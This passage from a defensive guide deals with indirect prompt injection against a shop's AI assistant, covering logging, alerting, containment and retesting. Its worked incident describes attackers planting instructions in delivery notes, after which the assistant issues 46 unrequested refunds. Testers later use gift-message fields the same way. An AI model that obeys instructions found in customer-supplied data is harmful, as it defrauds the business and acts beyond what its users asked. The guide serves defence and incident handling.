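Rankings of models need the same details, plus evidence that the order holds elsewhere. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on the same four groups of tasks and two attack surfaces to examine whether such comparisons stay stable. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes an adaptive method for comparing 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. If two tests use different models and different tools, nobody can tell which caused a difference in the results. The shop should therefore repeat the important tests on its own assistant, with its own tools and documents, whichever model ranks first.

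### What to log and when to raise an alarm

Even good tests miss things, so the shop needs records that let staff reconstruct a failure. For each conversation, the software should record:

- the account and the time
- the versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools
- where each piece of text in the prompt came from
- every tool call the model requested, and whether the software allowed it
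- who approved the action, if anybody did

The source of each text the assistant reads is easy to leave out of the record and hard to recover later. Without it, staff can see that the assistant requested a refund, but not that it had just read a stranger's review.

An alert for every suspicious text would give staff too many false alarms. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) recommends alerting people when a session contains text flagged by a classifier, followed by an action that matters under the organisation's policy. The software should record which step led to which, because two events can be close in time without being connected. At the shop, the software should alert staff promptly when a flagged text leads to a refund request, but a flagged review followed by an answer about kettles can wait for the weekly check.

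Most alerts have both an innocent and a hostile explanation:

| Alert | It could be an accident | It could be an attack | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that the customer never asked for | The model misread a complaint | Somebody planted an instruction | Hold the payment |
| Many refused tool calls from one account | A tool has a confusing description | Somebody is refining an attack | Slow the account down |
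| Several customers report the same dangerous advice | A product page is wrong | Somebody planted false reviews | Replace the answer with the manufacturer's warning |
| Somebody uses a planted test key | Unlikely | Somebody read the shop's prompts | Replace real keys that were in prompts |

The first step is the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack, so staff shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before taking it.

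### Stopping the damage and finding the cause

Staff should switch off the affected tool and leave the rest of the assistant running if that is safe. They also need to stop pending actions, such as queued refunds. If an attacker may have copied the tool's key, staff must cancel it at the service that accepts it, issue a new one and check how the old one was used. Hiding the tool from the model isn't enough, because the attacker can use the key without the assistant. The shop should practise these steps before launch, since staff may otherwise discover during an emergency that the only person with the necessary login is away.

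Before changing anything else, staff should save copies of the relevant logs and settings, including any conversations that are due for deletion.

The shop should first warn anyone in danger. If the assistant has told a customer that two products are safe to mix when they aren't, the shop should contact that customer immediately, even if nobody knows why it happened. It should also report fraud to the payment company, and faults in the model or a tool to the company that supplies it. If personal data has leaked, the shop may have to tell a regulator and the people affected. Some laws require the report to the regulator within 72 hours, so the shop should look up its own deadlines and contacts in advance.

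To find the cause, staff can replay the conversation in a test copy and remove one part of the prompt at a time. If the failure disappears when they remove a review, the review contributed to it. They should run each version several times because the model's answers vary. The replay can't establish intent, so they also need to look at whether the text addresses an AI system, whether similar text appears in other accounts, and who gained from the result. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the shop should record the cause as unknown.

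### Why retraining isn't a patch

When a programmer fixes a flaw in ordinary software, other programmers can read the change and check that the faulty code path is gone. By contrast, retraining a model or installing a new filter changes how likely many behaviours are at once. The reported attack may stop working while a reworded version still works, and harmless requests may start to fail.

In Nassi's results, retraining standard detectors on examples of the delayed instructions cut successful attacks from 34.3 per cent to about 8 per cent. An attacker who can try repeatedly would still often succeed at that rate. The detectors were also trained on this particular kind of attack, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 raised more false alarms, which is the other common drawback.

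The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) arranges security practices by layer: the model, the guardrails and system design, the program around the model, and the tools. These layers also help a team decide where to make a repair. Changing the refund tool can rule out a particular payment, while changing the model can only make it less likely to request that payment. The shop should change the tool where it can, and change the model to reduce how often the tool has to block a payment.

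After a repair, staff need to rerun the reported attack several times and then test more widely. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when they reran them on the same, unrepaired model. If an attack works half the time, one failed rerun could easily be luck, but ten failures in a row would happen only 0.1 per cent of the time. Testers who know about the repair should then try to get around it, and staff should repeat the sample of ordinary conversations to see what the repair broke. The shop needs to run the same tests whenever its provider changes the model, even if nothing has gone wrong.

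### One incident from alert to closure

Eight months after launch, the shop's assistant automatically issues refunds of $50 or less. When a customer asks about an order, the software gives the model the order record, including the delivery note the customer typed at checkout. Nobody marked these notes as untrusted on the shop's map.

| Time | What staff learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:40 | An alert reports four refunds in an hour to customers who asked only where their parcels were | An employee opens the four conversations |
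| 10:52 | All four parcels arrived, and the warehouse has no returns | She switches off automatic refunds and cancels the assistant's refund key, so refund requests go to staff |
| 11:30 | The tool records show 46 such refunds in the past month, worth $1,740 | She saves the conversations before the 30-day rule deletes them |
| 15:00 | In a test copy, the refunds happen again only when the prompt includes the delivery note | The shop stops sending delivery notes to the model |

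The thefts never reached the shop's $2,500 daily limit because they were small and spread over a month. Limits like this cap losses but don't help detect thefts that stay below them.

Staff then read the 46 notes. Forty-one came from eleven new accounts and contained nearly the same text, addressed to the assistant, so these were attacks. The other five came from long-standing customers who had written things like "take it back to the depot if I'm out". The model had treated these as requests to return the goods, so the same flaw had caused both fraud and honest mistakes.

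The shop closes the eleven accounts, reports them to the payment company and sends the hostile notes to the model provider. It lets the five honest customers keep their refunds, which cost $100 in total, and explains the mistake to them. The logs show that the assistant sent each order's personal data only to the customer who placed it. The shop therefore decides it has no data leak to report and records why.

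For the permanent repair, the website shows customers their delivery notes without passing the notes through the model. A new rule also lets the refund software pay automatically only if the warehouse has scanned a return or the delivery company has recorded the parcel as lost, and all other requests go to staff.

Staff begin the retest by sending the 46 old refund requests straight to the refund software, which refuses them all. Two testers who know about the new rule then spend two days trying to get around it. They get the model to request three false refunds by putting text in other fields, such as gift messages, but the software pays none of them. Finally, staff run 300 genuine refund cases from earlier months. The new rule holds back six because the warehouse was slow to scan the returns. At that rate, about 48 of the 2,400 automatic refunds a month would go to staff, adding less than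 an hour of work.

The shop issues a new refund key on Friday and turns automatic refunds back on with a daily limit of $500. It adds delivery notes and gift messages to its map as untrusted entries, and removes gift messages from the prompt. After two weeks without another false refund, it restores the $2,500 limit and closes the incident. The shop adds the 46 notes and the testers' three new attacks to the tests it runs before every change to the model, the prompt or a tool.
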